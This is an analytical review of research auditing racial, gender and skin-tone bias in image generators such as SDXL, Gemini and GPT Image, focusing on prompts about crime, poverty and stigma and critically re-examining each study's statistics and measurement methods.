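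The composite for "a welfare recipient" is more misleading about gender than about skin. The team's classifier labelled it a man, although CLIP labelled 56 percent of the 1,000 pictures behind it as women. Sampling error is about three points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced that majority. Labelling errors could have, if CLIP mistook one man in eight for a woman. A cautious reading is that SDXL drew men and women in roughly equal numbers, which viewers could not tell from the composite.

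The composite for "a volunteer" also counted as a man, although 58 percent of the pictures showed women. The composites for pharmacists and elites, with 61 and 63 percent women, counted as women. The median is the simplest explanation, since a narrow majority in the whole set may not be a majority at each point that affects the label, such as the jaw or the hairline.

The classifier may have contributed. According to the paper, OpenFace assigned the gender labels, but according to the supplement, DeepFace did. The supplement's account is more plausible, because the tool described in *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) detects facial landmarks, muscle movements, gaze and emotion, but not gender. *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepFace on photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. DeepFace labelled 73 percent of all the faces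 correctly but only 20 percent of the Black women, labelling the other 80 percent as men. A program with this weakness could easily label an evenly mixed, fairly dark composite "man".

Blending the pictures into composites also made the gender imbalance look larger. Ding and colleagues' broadest claim about gender is that men are the default, because only six of the 40 composites (15 percent) are women. In the separate pictures, women are the majority for eight prompts and average 24 percent across all 40. Men are still heavily over-represented compared with an even split.

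### Is the prisoner angry?

The team also scored each composite for happiness, sadness and anger. The prisoner composite scored 90.6 percent for anger, the felon 79.9, the inmate 56.9, the homeless person 25.8, the convict 14.2 and the welfare recipient 0.0. The lawyer scored 47.9, higher than the homeless person or the convict.

The score of 90.6 percent is the classifier's confidence that anger is the right label for one blended face. It does not measure how many prisoners looked angry or how angry the blended face looked. According to the survey's instructions, a tool had also predicted the emotion of every picture, but the table for individual pictures contains no emotion figures.

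The reliability of such a score depends on the classifier, and the paper and its supplement are not entirely clear about which one the team used. It may have been OpenFace 3.0, which Hu and colleagues found to be 60 percent accurate on a standard collection of photographs sorted into eight emotions. That is a respectable result for a hard task, since guessing would be right about an eighth of the time if the emotions were equally common, and the best specialised model they list reached 65 percent. But it still means that four in ten labels on real photographs were wrong. Median faces differ from the photographs such a tool is trained on because their fine lines and creases are smoothed away, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

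Some of the scores look doubtful. The farmer composite was labeled sad with 100.0 percent confidence and the pastor composite happy with 99.7. The felon and the convict differ by 66 points, though the prompts mean nearly the same thing. A small shift in the brow or mouth could have moved a composite from one label to another. The team could check this by splitting each prompt's pictures into ten random batches, then blending and scoring each batch. If the prisoner scored above 80 every time, that score would be reliable.

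There is some reason to trust the scores. Galton found that blending made convicts look less villainous, because individual peculiarities cancelled out. If blending also softens expressions, a scowl that remains visible in the median of 1,000 faces must be common among them. The inmate, prisoner and felon composites all scored above 50, and it is unlikely that all three readings are accidents.

The paper also reports that darker skin went with higher anger scores across the 40 composites (p < 0.001), with no significant link between skin tone and happiness. The 12 composites at Monk 8 or 9 average 44 percent on anger, against 7 percent for the 28 lighter ones. However, half of those 12 came from the prompts about crime. A model that drew criminals as both dark-skinned and scowling would produce this correlation even if it never connected skin tone with anger in any other setting.

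The pattern is weaker without the crime prompts. The other six dark composites still average 27 percent, well above the lighter ones, but four of them show the deportee, the refugee, the immigrant and the homeless person, whom photographers often show in distress. The street vendor's composite was as dark as the felon's but scored 0.1. Among the crime prompts, the convict had the darkest composite and the lowest anger score.

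The classifier might also be more likely to label dark faces as angry. Ding and colleagues cite research in which people perceived Black faces as more threatening. Comparing lighter and darker faces within a single prompt, such as "a prisoner", would hold the role constant, and having people rate the expressions would remove the need for the classifier. Without these tests, there is moderate evidence that SDXL draws several kinds of prisoner with hard expressions, and weak evidence that it associates dark skin itself with anger.

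### What people noticed in the portraits

To test whether composites convey bias to the public, the team recruited about 300 US adults, chosen to match the population by gender, age, race and political affiliation. After an attention check, 291 remained. The software randomly assigned 150 of them to see the 40 captioned composites and 141 to see a table with the percentage of men and women and the mean Monk tone for each prompt. Participants then judged how the AI had depicted five broad categories, including "criminal-related" and "vulnerable" roles. They had not seen these categories beforehand, so they had to generalise from memory.

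Both groups judged the criminal and vulnerable roles to be much darker-skinned and the white-collar roles much lighter-skinned. Those who saw the portraits spent an average of 56 seconds on them, 32 percent less than the 83 seconds spent by those who saw the table. The two groups reported similar confidence and understanding.

Only the portrait group saw a significant male skew in the vulnerable roles, which was the one point on which the groups' answers differed. They were right about the direction, since men make up about two thirds of the pictures for the marginalized prompts. The portraits may have made the skew easier to notice by exaggerating it, since five of the six composites for these roles count as men.

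Ding and colleagues conclude that the portraits communicate bias as effectively as the table. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. With groups of this size and the team's strict threshold of p < 0.01, a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations would not have counted as significant. Participants rated the table slightly clearer and slightly more suitable for the public, both by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those differences could be due to chance or be small real advantages for the table.

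Both formats lowered participants' opinion of AI. Agreement that AI treats all groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale, and trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13. The team measured these opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the drop lasted. The paper acknowledges that some participants may have reported biases they already expected AI to have.

The portraits appeared to matter most for Republicans, who rated the patterns a more serious concern after seeing portraits (3.90) than after seeing the table (3.02). Democrats were highly concerned either way. This difference between the parties was one of only two significant results among 114 tests of this kind, and chance alone would produce about one at the team's threshold. If the difference is real, it would be useful to anyone trying to reach sceptical audiences.

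Owens and colleagues had already found that people's responses to evidence of bias can depend on the audience. They showed participants the errors of software that guesses gender from a photograph, either as numbers or as averaged faces. In a mostly white sample of 228, the two formats conveyed about the same amount of bias. In a sample of 223 Black participants, the faces conveyed more bias than the numbers, and participants also found the software less acceptable for uses such as airport security. Ding and colleagues found no such difference by race, but their survey was a weak test because it had only 40 Black participants and compared white people with everyone else.

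Ding and colleagues warn that composites could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose if people share them without an explanation. A dark-skinned face captioned "a felon" looks like a claim about felons unless the viewer knows that a model invented it. The team's safeguard is an online exhibit, which several Duke courses already use. In *The Latent Gaze*, Ding opens the exhibit with a generated face and a statement that it isn't a real person, then explains how the blending works before inviting visitors to explore the portraits. A screenshot of a single composite would leave out that explanation. The survey covered participants' views of AI but not their views of felons or homeless people, so it can't show how serious the risk is.

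## Skin tone across 93 stigmatized identities and three model versions

Wilson and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion (v1.5, v2.1 and SDXL), using a much longer list of conditions than Ding and colleagues, who tested only one version. They conclude that stigmatized people came out darker-skinned with each release, and that SDXL also made them look more alike. Their figures support both conclusions on average, but nearly the same changes appeared in pictures of people with no stigma.

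### The prompts and the measurements

Psychologists compiled the list of 93 stigmas in 2018. It includes psoriasis and old age, as well as drug dealing, gang membership, having a criminal record, being on parole after prison, homelessness, living in public housing, and being "working class or poor". Each prompt asked for a full-colour, front-facing photo of "a person who is", "has" or "does" one of the items on the list, against a neutral background in daylight. A comparison prompt, which the team calls "No Stigma", asked for the same kind of photo of "a person". The team generated 50 pictures for each of the 94 prompts in each of three model versions, for a total of 14,100.

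This wording differs usefully from that of Ding and colleagues. "A person who has a criminal record" may have been convicted years ago, so the phrase gives less reason to add a uniform or a cell to the image than "an inmate" does.

Wilson and colleagues measured skin colour using the method of Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*. A neural network marks the skin, then software groups the skin pixels by colour and takes a weighted average of the three largest groups, so a small highlight on the nose has little effect. Thong and colleagues call the result apparent skin colour because lighting also affects it.

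To measure variety, the team averaged the skin colours of all the pictures for a prompt and calculated how far each picture lay from that average:

spread = average of ΔE(cᵢ, c̄)

Here cᵢ is the skin colour in picture i, and c̄ is the average colour for the prompt. If every face had the same colour, the spread would be zero.

### Darker skin with and without a stigma

The table gives the mean lightness (L*) for some of the groups into which the team sorted its prompts. Lower values are darker.

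| Prompts (number) | v1.5 | v2.1 | SDXL | Fall from v1.5 to SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Stigma (1) | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 | 8.55 |
| All stigmatized identities (93) | 66.49 | 59.56 | 57.49 | 9.00 |
| Disability (11) | 69.73 | 62.00 | 61.01 | 8.72 |
| "Other", including crime and homelessness (20) | 64.21 | 57.23 | 55.14 | 9.07 |
| Ethnicity (7) | 62.23 | 54.76 | 48.94 | 13.29 |
| Working class or poor (1) | 61.22 | 52.93 | 38.06 | 23.16 |

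Mean L* fell by 9 points across the stigmatized identities, which is the basis for the paper's claim that SDXL's skin tones are 13.53 percent darker. It fell by 8.55 points, about 95 percent as much, in the No Stigma condition, where the prompt mentioned no stigma. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the darkening does not seem unique to stigmatized people, but their abstract omits this.

The No Stigma figures come from only 50 pictures per version. If tones vary as much within that prompt as across the whole set, the sampling error on the No Stigma drop is nearly four points either way. Even if the true drop were at the low end of that range, slightly more than half of the darkening would be general rather than specific to stigmatized identities.

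Most of the prompts show no sign of a link between stigma and dark skin in SDXL. Seven of the 93 name an ethnic group, such as Black or South Asian, so darker skin partly follows from the wording. Excluding those seven and "working class or poor", the identities average 58.3, the same as No Stigma. SDXL gave people with disabilities somewhat lighter skin than that. Seven of the twelve groups, containing 56 of the 93 identities, average lighter skin than No Stigma in SDXL, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that stigmatized subjects tend to be darker in most cases.

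Hue followed a similar pattern. Between v1.5 and SDXL, the average hue angle rose by 10 degrees for stigmatized identities, moving from red towards yellow, and by 7 degrees for No Stigma. Wilson and colleagues treat yellower skin as a sign of a stronger link with stigma. By that standard, stigmatized identities still fared slightly better than No Stigma in SDXL, with skin about 3 degrees redder.

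Some of the general darkening may come from the lighting in the pictures. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated pictures of 20 occupations with the same three versions. Their classifier labelled 57 percent of the people white in both v1.5 and v2.1, and 61 percent in SDXL. If the updates had made Stable Diffusion draw more dark-skinned people in general, those shares should have fallen. The prompts were different, so this is only a hint that v2.1 and SDXL draw much the same mix of people as v1.5, but in darker colours.

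### One prompt about poverty

The L* for "working class or poor" fell by 23 points, nearly three times as much as for No Stigma. SDXL's pictures of people described only as working class or poor averaged 38.06, which is 20 points darker than No Stigma and about 5 points lighter than its pictures of people described as Black or African American (32.68).

Wilson and colleagues report that the skin tone score for the Black or African American prompt fell 13.2 points between v2.1 and SDXL, from 45.88 to 32.68. Their table shows a larger drop for the poverty prompt, 14.9 points, although they call darkening this large unique to the Black or African American identity.

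This result comes from 50 pictures made with one prompt. The 20-point gap is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on a mean of 50 pictures is two or three points. But one prompt is a narrow basis for a claim about poverty, especially when it combines "working class" and "poor." "Working class" might produce a miner with soot on his face or a farmhand in harsh sun. The prompts about manual and service work offer a partial check. They averaged 59.60 in SDXL, slightly lighter than No Stigma, so the word "poor" probably caused most of the darkening. Running the two terms separately would show whether it did.

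A technical change could also have contributed. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, found that Stable Diffusion up to v2.1 could only make pictures of medium brightness. The cause lies in the noisiest step of training, where the network should see nothing but noise. It actually saw

noisiest input = 0.068 × picture + 0.998 × noise

The network learned to infer the picture's overall brightness from the small remnant of it that was left. Generation starts from pure noise, which averages zero, so the network steers the picture toward medium brightness. In the last stage of SDXL's training, Podell and colleagues used offset noise, which shifts the noise in a whole channel up or down together. According to Lin and colleagues, offset noise allows very dark and very bright pictures, sometimes darker or brighter than the training data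 would justify.

SDXL could therefore make darker pictures than v2.1, and some of the drop for "working class or poor" may reflect that. It can't explain all of the drop, because the old limit applied to the picture as a whole. v2.1 could still draw a dark face against a pale background, and it drew much darker skin (45.88) when the prompt asked for a Black person. Offset noise also can't explain the general darkening, since more than three quarters of it came with v2.1, which had the old limit. Wilson and colleagues did not test for this effect, but someone could by retraining v2.1 with the correction Lin and colleagues propose and rerunning the poverty prompt.

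Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, measured perceived race in the same three versions, also with 50 pictures per prompt. For "poor person", the most common label was Black in v1.5 (46.8 percent) and v2.1 (57.1 percent), but Asian in SDXL (70.5 percent). White was the label for at most about 2 percent of the people in each version.

The SDXL figure is hard to reconcile with other results. The label "Asian" covered East and Southeast Asian faces, which would rarely have skin as dark as an L* of 38, and AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier had labelled most of SDXL's "poor" faces Black. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the discrepancy. So may the labelling, because the two classifiers that Wu and colleagues used agreed on race for only 56 percent of the pictures, and human annotators had to settle the rest. All three audits nonetheless found that SDXL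 links poverty with people who aren't white.

### Crime and homelessness in an average of twenty

Wilson and colleagues included prompts about criminal records, parole and homelessness, but reported skin tone only as an average for a group called "Other", which also covers divorce, polyamory, past abortion, being transgender, immigration and a dozen more identities. The group average was 2.6 points darker than No Stigma in v1.5, 0.9 in v2.1 and 3.2 in SDXL, a small gap with no clear trend.

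An average of 20 prompts could hide a large effect in a few of them. Seven of the 20 concern a criminal record, parole, sex offending, drug dealing, gang membership, homelessness or living in public housing. If the other 13 had the same skin tone as No Stigma in SDXL, these seven would have to average about 49, roughly nine points darker. But the published figures are also compatible with the seven being no darker than average, if the prompts for documented and undocumented immigrants, which are in the same group, produced very dark skin.

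For these groups, the separate figures from Ding and colleagues, such as a mean Monk tone of 8.22 for SDXL's images of homeless people, are better evidence. Their prompts did not specify the lighting, however, so it would be worth measuring skin tone in the daylight pictures separately for each prompt. If the people generated for "a person who is homeless" still had dark skin in daylight, gloomy scenes could not explain the result.

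### Faces that look alike

A generator can get a group's average skin tone right and still misrepresent the group. Suppose half the people in it have an L* of 70 and half have 46. If every generated face has an L* of 58, the average is correct, but no face matches the skin tone of anyone in the group. Wilson and colleagues call this flattening and count it as a bias in its own right. Viewers would see only one way for such a person to look, and people who look different would not see themselves in the pictures.

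The team suggests that this could lower people's self-esteem, but did not test this on viewers. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2026) point out in *I don’t see myself represented here at all* that research on such harms has mostly relied on computational methods. They instead collected responses from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 people.

Skin tones became more uniform in SDXL. The standard deviation of L*, a measure of spread, was about 11 in both earlier versions and 8.2 in SDXL. In three collections of real face photographs, it was between 10.1 and 12.0. Two of these collections contain web pictures taken in all kinds of light, which widens their range. The Chicago Face Database is a fairer comparison because its 739 faces were photographed under standard conditions, and its standard deviation of 10.1 is still higher than SDXL's.

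Like the darkening, most of this change was general. The average spread fell from 8.17 in v1.5 to 4.56 in SDXL for stigmatized identities, and from 7.98 to 4.79 for No Stigma. In SDXL, the "Other" group had a spread of 4.82, almost the same as No Stigma, while "working class or poor" had more variety (6.57). These results are good evidence that SDXL makes people in general look more alike, but there is hardly any evidence that the effect is stronger for people with criminal records or without homes.

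Wilson and colleagues argue otherwise, on the grounds that 64.82 percent of SDXL's stigmatized pictures lay closer to their prompt's average than the mean distance for No Stigma. (The abstract gives 60.29 percent, which is the figure for v2.1 in the body of the paper.) But a share above half is normal even when two sets are equally varied, because a few pictures far from the average pull the mean distance up, leaving most pictures below it. In v1.5 the share was 60.48 percent, although the stigmatized pictures were slightly more varied on average than the No Stigma ones.

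The team also reports that about 67 percent of SDXL's pictures of stigmatized identities were within a ΔE of 5 of their prompt's average skin tone, up from about 30 percent in the earlier versions. The team concludes that viewers may not notice any difference in skin tone. But the threshold of 5 comes from research on matching skin for face transplants, and it applies to two skin tones side by side. The team instead measured each picture's distance from an average, and two faces that are each 4 units from the average, in opposite directions, differ by 8. If the colours are scattered randomly, two pictures typically differ by about 1.4 times their typical distance from the average, or about 6.5 in SDXL and 11.5 in v1.5. Viewers could probably still tell many pairs of SDXL faces apart by skin tone, but less easily than before.

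Despite this loss of variety, people choosing between pictures from four models in a test by Podell and colleagues picked one of the two SDXL variants about 85 percent of the time. People who compare single pictures cannot notice that a model keeps drawing the same skin tone. Wilson and colleagues suspect that SDXL lost the rarer tones because its training data included generated images, but Podell and colleagues disclose only that they used an internal dataset.

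### Are newer versions worse?

Wilson and colleagues present their results as evidence against the assumption that newer models are fairer. The three versions came out between October 2022 and July 2023, so the results cover two updates by one company, not a long-term trend. Whether those updates made the models less fair also depends on the measure.

On perceived race, Wu and colleagues found a slight improvement. For ten descriptions, including "poor person", "thug" and "illegal person", they measured how far the mix of six racial labels was from an even split:

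MAD = (1/6) × Σ |xᵢ − 1/6|

Here xᵢ is the share of pictures with label i. The result is 0 for an even split and 0.278 when every picture has the same label. The average fell from 0.170 in v1.5 to 0.154 in SDXL. But the formula doesn't measure which group is over-represented, so a stereotype can move from one group to another without changing the score. Pictures for "illegal person" were 90 percent Latino in v1.5, 63 percent Black in v2.1 and 67 percent Asian in SDXL. Pictures for "thug" were mostly Black in all three versions (98, 80 and 86 percent). A smaller average skew is a limited improvement if the faces for such words are still almost never white.

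SDXL did follow prompts that contradicted the stereotype better than earlier versions. Bianchi and colleagues could not get v1-4 to show an African man with a fancy house, and Wu and colleagues had the same trouble with v1.5 and v2.1. SDXL produced well-dressed men in front of impressive houses, including for Congolese and Zimbabwean men, though it still produced the stereotype for Ethiopians. This weakens the earlier claim that no wording can separate poverty from Blackness, at least for this model.

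The gender imbalance in pictures of occupations got worse in SDXL. It produced only men or only women for eight of the ten occupations that Wu and colleagues tested, compared with two in v1.5. Gupta and Brown, who used five wordings for each occupation, found a smaller change, from 77 percent men in v1.5 and v2.1 to 81 percent in SDXL. They ran SDXL at 512 by 512 pixels, about half the width and height its developers had tuned it for, which may have affected the result. But for "poor person", Wu and colleagues found that the share of men fell from 90 percent in v1.5 to 74 percent in SDXL.

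Gupta and Brown also tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the successor to SDXL, and the share of men dropped to 70 percent, lower than in any earlier version. Teachers and social workers went from mostly men to a roughly even split, but the share of men among pilots rose to 98 percent. The share of people labelled white rose slightly again, to 62 percent. None of the 20 occupations involves crime or poverty, so these results can't show whether the very dark skin that SDXL gave to "working class or poor" carried over to its successor.

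## What tests of newer models show

No research paper appears to have counted the kinds of people that current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney or Grok depict when asked for a felon, an inmate, a homeless person or a welfare recipient. The most detailed figures for such prompts are still those that Ding and colleagues published for SDXL, a 2023 model.

Researchers have tested the newer systems on other subjects. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including Midjourney v8, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Their prompts combined ethnic and national labels with eight occupations. The closest evidence on poverty comes from prompts about family income, and the closest on crime from edits to existing faces.

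### High and low income in 210 occupations

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked three commercial generators for portraits of people in 210 occupations. Each prompt described someone "from a high income family" or "from a low income family" who was facing the camera for a government ID photo. A stricter version of each prompt also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. The team obtained 2,515 usable portraits, and an AI model, GPT-5 mini, compared each one with the Monk skin tone scale.

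| Generator | Mean Monk tone, high income | Mean Monk tone, low income | Dark skin (Monk 6–10), high income | Dark skin (Monk 6–10), low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 2% | 40% |
| Grok-2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 9% | 35% |

All three generators gave the low-income people darker skin. Both sides of the comparison used the same occupations, so the difference must come from the words about income. Those words are a milder cue than "a homeless person", which describes someone's present situation, because an accountant from a low-income family may be well off now.

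The main weakness is the measuring tool, GPT-5 mini. Its skin-tone ratings of reference photographs were off by 0.93 steps on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but a systematic error would remain. Such an error is possible because GPT-5 mini was given the whole portrait, including the clothes. If it had learned to associate worn shirts with dark skin, it could have rated the same skin as darker in the low-income portraits. However, that bias would have to be larger than the tool's average error to explain the gaps of about one and a half steps in Gemini's and GPT-5's portraits. Measuring the colour of the skin pixels would show whether the gaps are real.

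The study also has no prompts that leave income out, so it can't show whether "low income" made people darker or "high income" made them lighter. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) provides a rough comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. When prompts didn't mention income, the average Monk skin tone was between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the wording. The low-income portraits fall in that range, and the high-income ones are much lighter. Gemini may therefore have lightened high-income people more than it darkened low-income people. This is only a hint, because Balestri measured pixels and corrected for lighting.

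The low-income averages of about 5 are also well below the 8.22 that Ding and colleagues measured for SDXL's homeless people. Part of the difference comes from the methods, since shadows probably made the SDXL values too dark. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) shows mostly lighter faces for "someone struggling financially" and mostly darker ones for "a person suspected of crime".

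### Models that draw almost everyone white

Balestri used four prompts that specify no personal traits: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". He ran each one 400 times in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 400 times in GPT Image 1.5. DeepFace, the classifier that Owens and colleagues had tested, labelled 96 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 97 percent of those in GPT's as white. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black, and 38 of GPT's.

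DeepFace makes mistakes, but the skin measurements support its labels for GPT. For each of the four prompts, fewer than 1 percent of GPT's faces had skin of Fitzpatrick type IV or darker. Gemini drew women 94 percent of the time, while GPT drew men 71 percent of the time. GPT's share of men depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 99 percent for "a human being" and 28 percent for "someone".

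A strong white default can make a model look unbiased on a word like "poor". *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Flux-1, a newer open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs. It grouped prompts about personal traits into positive ones, such as "attractive" and "smart", and negative ones, such as "ignorant" and "poor". Human raters labelled as white 79 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's faces for positive traits and 81 percent for negative traits. For Flux-1, the shares were 98 and 100 percent. Porikli and Porikli concluded that racial bias was insignificant for these traits in both models. The 8,000 pictures they collected from Google image search showed much less racial difference overall between positive and negative prompts than the generated images did.

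The Stable Diffusion result can be consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that at most about 2 percent of the people v1.5 drew for "poor person" looked white, because Porikli and Porikli averaged "poor" with other words. For example, if nine of ten negative words produced 90 percent white faces and "poor" produced 2 percent, the average would be 81 percent, the figure Porikli and Porikli report. Readers can therefore infer very little about how the model depicts poverty from an average over many traits.

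The same explanation doesn't work for Flux-1, because its figure of 100 percent rules out any word having produced many non-white faces. But the sample may have been small. All the Flux-1 percentages for these two groups are even numbers, as they would be if the team had labelled 50 pictures in each. If so, "poor" might account for only a handful of them.

A model that draws white people by default can still stereotype crime. According to the study's table, 67 percent of the people Flux-1 drew for "terrorist" looked Middle Eastern and 33 percent looked white, though the paper's text puts the Middle Eastern share above 90 percent. A strong enough association can evidently override the default, but nobody knows whether "felon" has such an association in this model.

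An auditor needs to test "a person" alongside "a felon" to tell whether the word "felon" affects the race of the people a model draws or the results just reflect its default. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 33 percent of the faces SDXL produced for "a photo of a person" were Black, while Balestri found none with Gemini. If Gemini drew 10 percent of felons as Black, that share would be lower than SDXL's, but the word "felon" would have raised it from zero. A model that drew every felon and every doctor as white would avoid the stereotype but exclude everyone else, which Wilson and colleagues also count as a harm.

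### Comparing defaults with the US census

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, by Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), tests defaults against real populations. The team asked for people with a given job, home town or surname, since the US census records the racial make-up of each. It chose 50 of each kind and requested 100 pictures per prompt from Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of each person. To compare the labels with the census, the team calculated the total variation distance:

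TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the share of pictures with racial label x, and Q(x) is that group's share in the census. The result is the fraction of pictures that would need a different label to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which drew too many Asian people and too few white people relative to the US population.

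All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast drew only 172 in about 15,000 pictures, although the team had deliberately included places and surnames with large Black populations. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where the real share was above 5 percent. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (an average kappa of 0.715) and the disagreements were concentrated in the Hispanic category.

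The study also suggests that Stable Diffusion's very dark rendering of Black people carried over from earlier versions into a later one. Black people in Stable Diffusion 3.5 had an average skin lightness (L*) of 31.5, compared with 48.0 in Flux Schnell and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast. Wilson and colleagues, whose measuring method the team adapted, had found almost the same value as in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (32.68) when they asked SDXL for a Black or African American person. The newer study's prompts don't test whether the word "poor" still produces skin that dark.

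The team found no significant relationship between an occupation's median earnings and how light the skin of Black people was in Flux Schnell's pictures. This doesn't contradict Maurya and colleagues, who stated the income outright and included people of every race. A model could show Black people in poorly paid jobs more often without making their skin any darker.

Results for one brand can also vary between studies. Porikli and Porikli found that Flux-1 drew nearly everyone white, while *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that the racial mix in FLUX.1-dev's images depended on the role. The same paper found that faces were mostly Asian in DALL·E 3 and often white in Grok-2. "Flux" covers several models with different settings, and the studies used different prompts, so a finding about "Flux" means little without the exact version and prompt wording.

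### Adding a criminal record to a face

The closest test of how commercial systems depict people with criminal records asked them to edit existing portraits. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave AI-generated portraits to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini. One prompt told the model to make the person look, for example, Hispanic and "with a criminal record", or Hispanic and without one, and prohibited mugshots, signs and numbers. Another asked for a character in a thriller who turns out at the end to be innocent or to have a criminal record. The two systems carried out more than 97 percent of these requests.

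The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If a criminal record made no visible difference, the classifier would be right about half the time. It was right 71 to 77 percent of the time for Gemini and 86 to 87 percent for GPT. As a check, they split the pictures of people with a criminal record into two halves and tried to tell those apart, then did the same with the pictures of innocent people. Accuracy in these tests was between 43 and 52 percent.

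Both systems therefore give people with criminal records a recognizable look. They produce on request the criminal type that Galton failed to find by blending prison photographs. The accuracy figures don't show which features set these images apart. Stubble, tattoos, a scowl, harsher lighting or slightly darker skin could each be enough for a classifier.

The experiment can't show which race the models would choose for someone with a criminal record, because every prompt named a race. But an auditor could use the same design to test whether a model links crime to skin tone within a single race, by measuring the skin tone of each face before and after the edit. The model would be making that link if "Black and with a criminal record" produced darker skin than "Black and without a criminal record".

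### Photos, storyboards and comics

All these tests use single pictures of one person. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) instead gave six generators short situations involving two people and asked for a photo, a storyboard or a four-panel comic. In one situation, an optometrist and a truck driver both offer to raise money for their church. One does very well and the other only causes trouble, but the prompt doesn't specify which. A picture counted as biased if it showed the truck driver as the incompetent one, counter-biased if it showed the optometrist that way, and neutral if a viewer couldn't tell.

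Of the photos generated by four commercial models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, 25.9 percent were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that stories reveal biases that photos do not.

Their table supports a more limited conclusion, that comics contain more stereotypes than photos in total, but not a higher proportion among pictures that aren't neutral. Averaged over the four models and both test languages, English and Korean, the counter-biased share rose even more steeply than the stereotyped share, from about 11 percent of photos to 37 percent of comics. The neutral share shrank because a comic has to show who made the mess. Among the pictures that were not neutral, about 70 percent of photos followed the stereotype, compared with 54 percent of comics.

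The comics can still differ in how they explain a failure. When the truck driver failed, the pictures showed confusion and incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, they gave a busy schedule as the excuse. A count of who failed would not capture this difference. A comic about a theft could likewise show one thief with a hungry family to feed and another only scowling. Only ten of the 70 situations in each language concerned socioeconomic status, and the rest concerned traits such as age, religion and disability.

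SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, the two open models in the test, produced almost no biased pictures because they often failed to draw the situation in the prompt at all. 93.6 percent of their pictures were neutral. By this measure SDXL is one of the least biased generators, but it drew some of the most stereotyped faces in other audits, so a low bias score means little unless the model can also follow the prompt.

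### Rewritten prompts and missing pictures

Many newer systems pass the user's prompt through a language model before drawing the image. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) documents the built-in instructions for this step in three open systems: Qwen-Image, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2. The language model expands a short prompt into a detailed description, which can include a gender or other traits the user didn't specify. One expansion of a neutral prompt refers to the person as "he" and describes him wearing a worn leather jacket and a faded blue shirt.

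When a language model rewrites prompts before they reach the image model, an audit of "a welfare recipient" may be measuring what the language model writes about welfare recipients. Rewriting can also work against a stereotype, as when OpenAI earlier added diverse traits to prompts for DALL-E 2. If a company turns rewriting on in its app but not in the interface that researchers use, the same model could depict people differently for app users and researchers. Auditors who can see the rewritten prompt should save it with each picture, because it shows whether a trait came from the prompt's wording or from the image model.

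Refusals cause a different problem, since an audit can only count the images a generator produces. Suppose a generator refuses 30 of 100 requests for a felon, and 35 of the 70 people it draws have dark skin. The auditor would report that 50 percent have dark skin. If the generator had answered every request, the figure could have been anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. The missing images may also differ from the rest, because a system that checks finished images might block the most demeaning ones. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "censorship bias" for filters that selectively suppress or alter content about certain identities.

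*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much missing pictures can affect a comparison of generators. The researchers gave four generators 1,831 scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, and an AI judge scored each picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5. GPT Image 2 scored highest at 3.49, followed by Qwen-Image at 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22 and Nano Banana 2 at 3.16. But Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 percent of the requests, mostly those involving race, religion or a profession. If the missing pictures had averaged more than about 3.4, Nano Banana 2 would have scored worse than Stable Diffusion 3. They would have needed to average nearly 4.7 for it to overtake GPT Image 2, so the order of those two is fairly safe.

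The benchmark by Dai and colleagues is less useful for measuring stereotypes about poverty. It includes 73 scenes about socioeconomic status, but the judges could not tell which side of the contrast was shown in more than 70 percent of the neutral pictures of this type. The researchers warn that a low stereotype rate for such scenes doesn't mean the model avoids the stereotype.

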